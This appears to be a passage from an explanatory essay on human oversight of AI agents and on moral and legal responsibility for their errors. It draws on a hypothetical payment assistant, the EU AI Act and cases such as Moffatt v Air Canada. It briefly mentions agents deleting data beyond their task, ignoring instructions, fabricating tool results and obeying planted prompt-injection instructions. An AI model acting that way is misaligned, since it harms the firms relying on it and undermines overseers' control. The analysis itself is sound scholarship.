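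For the wholesaler, software could release a payment if the account has not changed, the amount is normal and the invoice matches an order. It would send everything else to the clerk. If that came to ten payments a day, the clerk could spend three minutes on each and finish in half an hour.

If the register lists an out-of-date account, this selection would miss a payment to it because the payment would look routine. The clerk could also check five randomly chosen routine payments a day. This would rarely find an isolated mistake, but if a fault affected 5% of routine payments, the clerk would have about a 72% chance of finding it within a five-day week.

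The wholesaler can also measure how well its clerk reviews requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load and planting known errors among the requests to see how many the reviewer catches. The harness would block the planted payments even if the clerk approved them. If the clerk approves 12 of 20, the firm knows that its approval step is weak before a real error reveals the weakness. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the test won't measure how well the clerk catches real errors.

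### Article 14 and Green's objection

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that only pays invoices probably falls outside this category. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text approved by the European Parliament in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the overseer must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

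- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe halt

Article 26 adds that the deployer must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements cover much of what an overseer needs, especially knowledge and power. Sterz and colleagues find little in them about the overseer's intentions, and criticise the list for mixing concrete demands, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding the system. The list also sets no limit on how many decisions one person may review and no minimum share of errors to catch. A clerk who has 18 seconds to review each payment could understand automation bias and still not have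 time to call a supplier.

The policy scholar Ben Green objects to relying on rules that require human oversight. He analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and, as Sterz and colleagues recount, found little evidence that people can reliably oversee AI systems in the way the documents expect. Such rules can then legitimise a flawed system, because an organisation may be allowed to use it on the basis of a check that does not work. If something goes wrong, the blame may also fall on the person who clicked "Approve". Green therefore wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before using oversight to justify deploying it.

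Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but do not want to abandon oversight. In some studies, operators caught errors made by automated systems, and better design and training can help. Sterz and colleagues propose judging each oversight arrangement by their four conditions.

Green's objection is strongest when human approval is the main reason for allowing a system to operate, and weaker when approval is an extra safeguard on a system that would be acceptable without it. If the wholesaler's clerk catches 40% of planted errors, approval is a useful addition to fixed limits and a register of accounts, but it cannot justify removing them.

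## Who is morally responsible

In many runs, nobody clicks "Approve". Suppose Marlow Timber joins a group of companies and sends invoice 4718, for €2,600, under the name "Marlow Group". The furniture maker's assistant is running overnight without approvals. The register has no entry for Marlow Group, but it lists Marlow Marine, a boatyard that once sold the firm some varnish. The assistant links the two names and pays the boatyard, which has since gone bankrupt, so the firm will probably never get the money back. Nobody decided to pay Marlow Marine, there was no fraudster, and the integrator had tested the assistant on 500 invoices without a single wrong payment.

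### Four kinds of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility": causal, role, liability and capacity. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, start from this list. Liability can be moral (deserving blame) or legal (having to pay), and it helps to keep these apart. One person can have any of the resulting kinds without the others:

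| Kind | Meaning | Someone who has only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Helping to bring the outcome about | The bookkeeper at Marlow Timber who correctly put the group's name on the invoice |
| Role responsibility | Having a duty that comes with a position | A finance manager who joins the furniture maker the next morning and has to sort out the mistake |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving criticism for an act or omission | A visitor who notices the mistake while the bank could still stop the transfer, and keeps quiet out of spite |
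| Liability to pay | Having to make good the loss | An insurer that covers mistaken payments |

Hart's remaining sense, capacity responsibility, is the ability to understand and control what one does. Small children largely lack it. Whether an AI agent could itself be to blame depends partly on whether it could have this ability.

### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which is mainly about blame. Matthias argues that the operator of a machine is normally responsible for what it does if it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating instructions, whether written or implicit, give operators control by telling them what to expect.

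Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had control over it.
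2. Nobody has enough foresight of, or control over, a learning system's particular acts.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for those acts.

Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept that they will cause harm for which nobody is to blame.

The second premise only partly fits the payment to Marlow Marine. Matthias's lift kept learning while it worked, but the model behind the assistant normally stays the same from run to run. The integrator could therefore test the system the firm would later use. Still, nobody wrote a rule that linked Marlow Group to Marlow Marine, and the integrator could not have foreseen this payment. Controlling the payment would have been easier than foreseeing it. If the harness had held every payment where the names on the invoice and in the register differed, the money would have stayed in the account.

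The premise is more plausible for errors that remain after every reasonable check. Matthias adds that human supervision is often impossible or too expensive, and that simpler programs cannot do the work. That may be true of a vehicle on Mars, another of his examples, but not of a dozen invoices a month. A fixed pipeline would have stopped at the unknown name, and the clerk could have dealt with it in minutes.

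The first premise is too strong if it requires foresight of the exact outcome. A driver who hits someone while looking at a phone is to blame, even though the driver could not foresee who it would be. Similarly, the integrator could not foresee the payment to Marlow Marine, but it could foresee that an agent that accepts similar names will sometimes pick the wrong firm. Matthias rejects this kind of answer in a footnote, arguing that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help settle who is responsible.

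### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, takes the opposite view of such probabilities. The article is about a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon, which then bombs soldiers trying to surrender. On Himmelreich's definition, a person controls an outcome if they can give an order such that the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations.

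By this definition, the furniture maker's owner did not control whether Marlow Marine received €2,600, because a similar run might have ended differently. But the owner did control whether the firm risked a wrong payment, because the assistant could not have paid anyone if the owner had never connected it to the bank.

Himmelreich presents the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander did not control the particular harm.
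- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the particular harm.

Himmelreich rejects the third and holds the commander responsible for imposing the risk. Other philosophers reject the first, by defining control more loosely, or the second, by arguing that people can be responsible for bad luck or for the results of an earlier choice. These positions all come from general theories of responsibility. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate about AI parallels older disputes between these theories, particularly over how much reactions such as resentment matter.

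Two of Himmelreich's examples support the focus on risk. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies but is plainly responsible. In the second, a mountain-rescue commander sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber who will otherwise die. The climber and one ranger are killed. The commander has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, but may deserve no blame.

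The furniture maker's owner could be in the same position as the rescue commander. If the owner had studied the test results and capped the size of payments, Marlow Timber could fairly demand an explanation but might have no grounds to blame the owner. If the clerk had already reported two mix-ups over similar names and the owner had ignored them, the owner would be negligent.

Control over a risk does not establish much by itself, because the broad outcome that the commander controls includes missions in which nothing goes wrong. Himmelreich claims only that the commander meets the control condition for responsibility. Blame also depends on how large the risk was, what the person knew and what they did about it. The argument also applies only to people who had a choice, and the clerk, whom the owner told to use the assistant, had much less choice.

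### Taking responsibility without being at fault

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) summarizes the argument as follows. If responsibility can be traced to a person, there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and it is a mistake to insist on blaming someone.

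People accept that no one is to blame for a landslide. But if a human bookkeeper had guessed and paid Marlow Marine, Marlow Timber could have blamed the bookkeeper. The furniture maker chose to replace the bookkeeper with software, so it cannot treat the mistake as a natural event. Tigard's argument still shows that the lack of a culprit is not in itself a reason to find one.

People can also accept responsibility for something that was not their fault. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* is about whether someone could fill a responsibility gap simply by performing a certain speech act. Suppose the owner tells every supplier in advance, "If our assistant pays the wrong firm, I will put it right." If that happens, the owner has a duty to explain, apologise and pay. The promise does not make the owner blameworthy, just as a false confession does not make an innocent person guilty.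 But Marlow Timber mostly wants its €2,600 and an explanation, and it can get both without anyone being to blame. The promise does have to come from somebody with money and authority, so the same words from the clerk would be worth little.

### Several gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias identified only one of at least four gaps. Each has its own causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. The last column applies their distinctions to the invoice assistant:

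| Gap | What is missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Clear standards of care, such as tests that an integrator must run before an agent can make payments |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affects | A complete trace and a named person who can interpret it |
| Public accountability | An explanation that a public body owes to citizens | For a town council that used the assistant, a contract that lets it disclose how the software works |
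| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Someone with the time and authority to check the whole system, starting before its first payment |

The two scholars criticise proposals that treat the problem as purely technical or purely legal. A model that explained its choices perfectly would help with the second gap, but the furniture maker might still have nobody assigned to read the explanations. A law that made the firm pay would compensate Marlow Timber but would not reveal what went wrong.

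Simpson and Müller argue that gaps in blame are old and often acceptable. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some such gaps are acceptable, but they point out that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is still disputed.

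### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are good because of tragic choices. In a tragic choice, moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. Whoever decides may suffer lasting guilt and face unfair blame. Handing the decision to another person only moves the burden, as happened when social media companies hired moderators to look at traumatic material. Danaher assumes that a machine does not suffer from having to choose, so giving it the decision could spare people this burden, but only if they then refrain from looking for someone to blame.

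Paying Marlow Marine was not a tragic choice, because there was a right answer and the assistant missed it. A choice might be tragic if the furniture maker had only €5,000 left one month and owed €5,000 to each of two small suppliers, either of which might go bankrupt without the money. Danaher's argument might then support letting a reliable system decide.

The owner still chose to delegate, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for the result. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when making the choice oneself would leave a moral stain, and that nobody should bear full responsibility for a tragic choice. This is a reasonable defence against blame, but a less convincing reason to leave the losing supplier without an explanation, especially if the firm ran short of money through its own mistakes.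 Danaher also acknowledges that people could use machines to disguise decisions they made themselves.

### Many hands

A harm can also lack a culprit when every part of a system is predictable. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Each person's contribution may be small and reasonable.

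Suppose the assistant originally sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong firm. Then four parties each make a sensible change:

- The model developer trains the model to give up less easily.
- The integrator lets the register search return similar names, so that spelling mistakes do not hold up payments.
- The furniture maker stops requiring approval for payments under €3,000.
- The bank stops checking names on transfers to accounts that the firm has paid before.

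If each change doubles the risk, the rate rises to 16 in 10,000. A firm that makes 144 payments a year then has a 21% chance of making at least one wrong payment that year, up from 1.4%. Each party can truthfully claim that its change alone would have added only one wrong payment in 10,000, but together the four changes add 15 because their effects compound.

Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing in 1996. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) lists it among her four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician entered certain wrong commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating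 that it hadn't. The technician would then give another dose, much as the invoice assistant repeats a payment after a timeout. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell what the key individuals had done.

When many people contribute to a harm, it can therefore be hard to tell who is at fault, and sometimes no one is. Better records help only in the first case. In the second, someone must be responsible for judging the four changes together. The furniture maker could ask its integrator to do this, and could then blame the integrator if it neglected the job.

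### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is spread out, blame often falls on the person closest to the failure. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, while its human operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. Backup water could not reach the reactor because workers had accidentally left other valves closed two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water. They shut off the remaining emergency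 pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged equipment that set off the accident.

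The wholesaler's clerk, who has 18 seconds to judge each payment, could end up in the same position. The log of a wrong payment would show that the clerk approved it, but probably not who decided that one person should approve 200 payments a day. Whether the clerk deserves any blame depends on the conditions for effective oversight, especially knowledge and the power to act.

People sometimes blame the manufacturer rather than the operator, as they did for the Therac-25 accidents. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see the fault and because the press reported the accidents only after months of investigation. People can also wrongly blame the machine, as newspaper sources apparently did in the case of *The Challenge Sverige*.

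### What tools change

When a clerk makes a payment on a model's advice, the clerk is the obvious person to ask about it, but there is no such person when the model makes the payment itself with a `pay` tool. *The AI Criminal Mastermind (2026)* argues that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one of them. This is true, but people can be blamed without having complete control, as employers can be for what their staff do.

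Tools also give people back some control. The harness, the schema and the payment limits are ordinary code, and Matthias agrees that programmers can inspect and correct such code line by line. The furniture maker's owner cannot predict which supplier the model will choose, but can limit each payment to €1,000. An owner who gives an agent an unrestricted command line when four narrow tools would be enough takes a larger risk and bears more responsibility for the result.

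The risks are also easier to foresee now, because fabricated results and prompt injection are well documented. A company that gives an agent free use of its bank account in late 2026 cannot credibly claim that nobody could have known about them, although that claim would have been much more plausible in 2023.

Every tool provider adds another party that might share responsibility for an error, and agents increasingly deal with other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to have any force, and that this gap could lead to conflicts, including between providers and their customers.

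### Responsibility as promises

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes a way to divide responsibility along a chain of systems, based on Promise Theory, which Burgess first developed to describe software that manages computers. A promise is any signal of what a person or program intends to do, and nobody can make one on another's behalf. This leads to the "Downstream Principle", which holds that whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision.

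Burgess uses "AI agent" for the wrapper around the model, which corresponds roughly to the harness. Applied to the payment to Marlow Marine, the principle gives this chain:

1. The model receives the prompt and is responsible for accepting it and for how it responds.
2. The harness receives the model's call to `pay`. It could refuse, so the integrator is responsible for carrying out the call.
3. The bank receives the request and is responsible for allowing access to the account.
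4. The harness receives the bank's reply and is responsible for deciding whether to trust it.
5. The owner has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user is responsible for choosing to use the whole chain.

This analysis is useful because it identifies every point where someone could have added a check. In the PocketOS case, those points would be Crane's decision to let an agent run where it could find a powerful token and Railway's decision to carry out the deletion without confirmation.

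The principle is less useful for assigning blame. In a tool-call loop, each party is downstream of another, so the principle makes each responsible for something without ranking their faults. Burgess expects the result will usually be a compromise between several parties. The principle also treats the ability to refuse as sufficient. Burgess holds that if a tool misreports its results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. But a harness that receives a plausible, outdated account number may have no way to detect the error, and then the integrator lacks the foresight that blame requires.

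A similar difficulty affects Burgess's view that terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, except for serious bugs. Burgess admits that people often agree to such terms with little thought. If the integrator had advertised the assistant as safe to run unattended while knowing that it confused similar names, a use-at-your-own-risk clause would not make the integrator's conduct any more honest. Burgess does allow that negligence, either in what someone promised or in what someone accepted, can shift the balance of blame.

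### Whether the agent itself could answer

Most of these arguments assume that the agent cannot be to blame. Himmelreich, for instance, treats autonomous weapons as "merely minimal agents", which can form beliefs and decide but cannot be morally responsible. According to *Asymmetric Communication (2026)*, some philosophers disagree and hold that a system could be a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction with others and judgment about norms.

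The best case for holding an AI system itself responsible is a comparison with companies. People blame a company for polluting a river even though it has no consciousness beyond that of its staff. Danaher reports that the philosopher Christian List has extended this reasoning to some AI systems, which might then bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. An agent can already give reasons for a payment and change its approach when someone objects. If it also kept stable policies over time and controlled funds to compensate people, it could do much of what we ask of a responsible company.

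The opposing case is that a model can produce the right words without being committed to them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing (2026)* argues that responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments as the author of its acts, and that the kind of model behind today's agents does not meet this condition. Other sceptics argue that models lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Suppose the invoice assistant writes to Marlow Timber, "I am sorry, and I will always check the name in future." This promise affects the next run only if the harness has put it in the context, and the integrator can delete it at any time.

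The comparison with companies also has a weakness. A company has its own money to lose, and it is made up of people who can feel shame, lose their jobs and change its rules. The assistant has no money or staff, so any penalty, including switching it off, would fall on the furniture maker. The assistant's explanation of the payment may also be inaccurate. For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about blame, although their strongest practical points concern how people set agents up and might not apply to agents designed differently.

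*Asymmetric Communication* questions both sides' assumption that the answer depends on which properties the system has. Burgess treats the question as partly practical, since it may be easier to regard the agent as a new individual when nobody can trace a decision to a particular human. Burgess imagines society treating agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. Even at the second stage, the owner would still bear some responsibility, just as a guardian has a duty to supervise a child.

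## When the law holds the deployer liable

A court can decide who pays for a wrong payment without deciding whether an AI agent deserves blame. It can only order a person or an organisation to pay, and at present an agent is neither. The usual argument for making the deployer pay runs as follows:

1. The deployer chose the system and put it to work for its own purposes.
2. It gave the system the access that made the harm possible, such as a place on its website or a login at its bank.
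3. It keeps the benefit when the system works.
4. Whoever chooses, equips and profits from a way of doing business must answer to outsiders for the results.
5. Therefore the deployer must answer for what the system states and does.

People rarely dispute the first three premises. The fourth is plausible because the furniture maker can cap payments or go back to paying invoices by hand, while Marlow Timber can do neither. But profiting from something does not normally make a person pay for every accident it causes. A shop profits from its delivery van, yet if the van hits someone, the shop generally pays only if somebody was careless.

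The conclusion also conflates whether the agent's statement or act counts as the deployer's own (attribution) with whether the deployer has to pay for it. A company can make a false statement in its own name and owe nothing, because it took reasonable care or nobody relied on the statement.

### A chatbot's promise

The best-known decision on attribution is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the full fare and applied within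 a week, but the airline would not pay.

The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline made it carelessly, that relying on it was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss. In a single paragraph, the tribunal attributed the statement to the airline because the chatbot was part of its website and it was responsible for everything there. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

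The case is weaker support for deployer liability than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave no information about its chatbot, so the tribunal did not know whether the chatbot used a language model or how the airline had built and tested it. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care mainly because the airline could not explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than another. That comes close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer itself. The tribunal is not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and a court with evidence of thorough testing might not make the same inference.

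### Google's summaries in Munich

A regional court in Munich examined attribution in much more detail when it ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishers had sued over the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the summary began with "Yes" and described the firm as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to unrelated companies. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source the summary cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers.

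Google relied on earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine has to act against unlawful content on other people's pages only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply them, for three main reasons:

- The summaries used their own words and structure, and answered the question instead of listing pages that might answer it.
- They made claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google had introduced the AI and alone could influence its algorithms.
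- The publishers could not sue the owners of the source pages, who had never made the claims. If Google did not have to answer for them either, the publishers might have no remedy.

The court added that Google could have compared the summaries with their sources. Google had not done so even after the publishers complained by email and through its online form.

The court attributed to Google only what the summaries stated. Neither summary contained the accusation that a publisher sold subscriptions unethically, and the court would not ban it merely because readers might infer it.

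The court issued an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition, and awarded no damages. German law allows such an injunction against whoever causes the interference, even without fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. Google was set to appeal, according to So (2026) in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

A Berlin court took a different view on 1 June. It held that users understand AI summaries as digests of other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so the two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but a higher court may have to choose between their reasoning.

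Google both developed and deployed its system. The furniture maker cannot influence the algorithms of the model it uses, so that part of the Munich reasoning does not apply to it. But it did choose to put the assistant in contact with its suppliers.

### Contracts made by software

Both disputes were about statements, but agents also place orders and accept offers. Before language models existed, US law had already settled part of the question of whether such actions bind the deployer. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which California and nearly every other state have adopted, an "electronic agent" is a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. It can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody read the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because software made it, as long as the software's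 action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

Suppose Marlow Timber offers the furniture maker 40 cubic metres of oak at €900 per cubic metre. The firm wants only four, but the assistant uses its `send_confirmation` tool to accept the whole offer. The firm cannot avoid the €36,000 bill just by proving that no employee saw the message. Marlow has received dozens of valid confirmations from the same address and has no reason to treat this one differently.

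The official commentary on the 1999 act explains the rule by calling an electronic agent a tool, and says that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

The act gives more protection to people who make mistakes than to companies whose software does. Someone who types 40 instead of four into a company's ordering system can sometimes cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. The furniture maker would instead have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. That might help if Marlow knew the firm had never bought more than five cubic metres and suspected an error.

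Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program did only what the programmer had told it to. That test is hard to apply to the oak order, since no programmer decided how the assistant should answer such an offer.

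Courts have said much less about agents that choose their own actions and cause harm outside a contract. English courts did not appear to have applied negligence law to any AI failure by July 2026, according to an expert statement quoted in the Law Gazette.

### "The software is not a legal person"

The statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest guidance on how English law would treat an agent's acts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts with government backing, which published it on 7 July 2026. It covers unintended harm. It is not binding, and Mills & Reeve quotes its warning that nobody should rely on it for "any particular circumstances". But in *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive.

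Lavy and colleagues start from the position that AI has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so any liability must rest with a person or company behind it. A deployer might still object that it did nothing wrong and that the agent made the mistake. The tribunal in *Moffatt* understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission".

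However, the fact that software is not a legal person can also help the deployer. If a human bookkeeper carelessly pays the wrong firm, the employer can be liable for the bookkeeper's negligence, however carefully it chose and supervised that person. This is called vicarious liability, and it requires another person who is liable in the first place. Lavy and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, although an employer can be for an employee who misuses it. A claimant has to show that the deployer itself was negligent, so a careful firm could be liable for fewer kinds of mistakes if it replaced the bookkeeper with an agent.

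Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, acknowledged this possible gap when the statement came out. According to the Law Gazette, he said that in the real world somebody has decided to use the AI, and that this decision usually causes the harm. But harm can still occur when the decision was reasonable.

English law sometimes holds the deployer liable through a duty it cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic software. If a fault in the software harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. A firm that merely pays invoices owes no comparable duty to most outsiders.

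Two American views of AI agents differ on whether a careful deployer can be liable. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects US consumers, regards them as tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders regard them as agents of whoever deploys them. A careless deployer is liable under both views. A careful deployer is normally not liable under the tool view, but it would be if courts treated software agents like employees and the software did something that would count as negligent in a person.

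Comparing the program to an employee fills the gap better, because a supplier should have the same protection whether a person or a program made the mistake. But it is hard to decide what counts as negligence in a program. A court could ask what a competent bookkeeper would have done with the same invoice and register. This test works for payments but less well for tasks that no person could do at the same speed or scale.

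Some scholars doubt that existing law can hold anyone liable. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) reports that many of them reject liability for developers and deployers because they see AI as uniquely disruptive. Lavy and colleagues disagree, arguing that English courts have adapted old principles to new technology many times.

### "It broke its instructions"

A deployer can show that it told the agent not to do what the agent did. Air Canada published the correct policy on its website, and the furniture maker instructs the assistant, in the tool description, to look up the supplier before paying.

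An outsider usually has no reason to know the deployer's instructions to the model, and a limit that only the deployer knows about does little to protect the outsider. Employers can similarly be liable for employees who break the rules while doing their jobs. The instructions are still relevant to whether the deployer took reasonable care, but they are weak evidence of it when the deployer could have enforced the limit in software and knew, or should have known, that models sometimes ignore instructions.

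California has barred the broadest version of this defence since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This covers the furniture maker as well as its integrator and the model developer.

The legislature was acting preemptively, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had won with this argument. Its only example of an attempt was *Moffatt*, and it repeated a news report that the airline had called its chatbot a separate legal entity. But in the decision, those words are the tribunal's summary of what the airline's argument amounted to.

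Section 1714.46 does not make the deployer liable automatically. It leaves open:

- evidence that the AI did not cause the harm
- evidence that the harm was not foreseeable
- any other affirmative defence, meaning an argument that defeats a claim even if its facts are true
- evidence that another person or company was also at fault

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill because they feared it would keep out evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim. For negligence, the California Legislature's *AB 316* lists these elements as a duty of care, a breach, and damage that the breach actually and proximately caused. "Proximately" means the link between breach and damage is close enough for the law to count it.

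The banned argument is close to some of the permitted ones. The furniture maker can argue that nobody could reasonably have expected an assistant to confuse two suppliers, but not that it owes nothing because the assistant chose Marlow Marine by itself. A defence lawyer will try to turn the banned argument into the permitted one. In practice, the section requires the lawyer to support it with evidence about what the firm knew and tested, rather than simply pointing to the software's independence.

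### "The user could have checked"

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Google argued similarly in Munich that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can open the sources.

The Munich court answered with a rule from press law. Many people read only the front page of a newspaper, so a publisher is liable for a headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it. Google's summaries were also complete in themselves and gave no hint that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

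The objection has more force when the deployer gives a clear warning. According to A&O Shearman, Lavy and colleagues think a court will probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. That is less likely if the company clearly labels the output as AI-generated and explains that nobody reviews it. Even then, the company may be making an implied promise about how it developed and tested the tool.

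A claimant's own carelessness can also reduce the damages without removing them. Mishcon de Reya cites the statement's example of someone who follows an AI's driving route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards and that a safer route exists. English courts are more likely to reduce damages in commercial cases, such as those involving suppliers, than in a case like Moffatt's.

When an agent acts, the affected person often has nothing to check. Moffatt could at least have clicked on a link, but Marlow Timber could not have seen the assistant's payment to Marlow Marine before the money left. Even if Marlow Timber had been warned earlier that "payments are automated", it could not have used that warning to prevent the mistake.

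### "Nobody could have foreseen the error"

The objection that the harm was unforeseeable carries the most legal weight, because foreseeability is part of negligence in both England and California. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes Lavy and colleagues' view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

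The words "of the kind" matter most because, as with moral blame, the firm need not have foreseen the specific payment to Marlow Marine, only that the assistant might confuse similar names. The more broadly a court describes the kind of act, the easier it is to foresee. "Paying the wrong supplier" is foreseeable for almost any payment agent, but "deleting the supplier register to resolve a duplicate entry" might not be for an agent that was supposed to have no access to the register. The statement leaves courts to decide case by case how broadly to describe the act, considering the system's abilities and limits, its autonomy, and how closely people supervised it or should have.

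The negligence will often lie in decisions people made about the system's design, testing and deployment before the run. A&O Shearman's examples for professionals include choosing an unsuitable model, failing to investigate an untested provider, and failing to check outputs. A professional who exercises no oversight over an AI system's output is likely to be negligent. Adding an approval button may not be enough if the clerk has no time to check the payments. A professional may sometimes also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

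Foreseeability is harder to judge when an outsider commits a crime. Lavy and colleagues compare an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers may stab people but is not generally liable when they do. The criminal's own decision usually breaks the chain of causation, but it does not protect a deployer that could and should have prevented the misuse. If a planted instruction got the invoice assistant to email one supplier's bank details to a stranger, the furniture maker would have trouble arguing that it had no reason to guard against such a well-known attack.

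Even if an error was foreseeable, the claimant must prove that the deployer's carelessness caused the harm. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without that carelessness, which an agent's behaviour can make hard to determine. Lavy and colleagues suggest that experts could rerun the system with different inputs or safeguards. Complete records can hurt a careless deployer's case, but a court may also draw conclusions against a deployer that failed to keep records that would have settled the matter.

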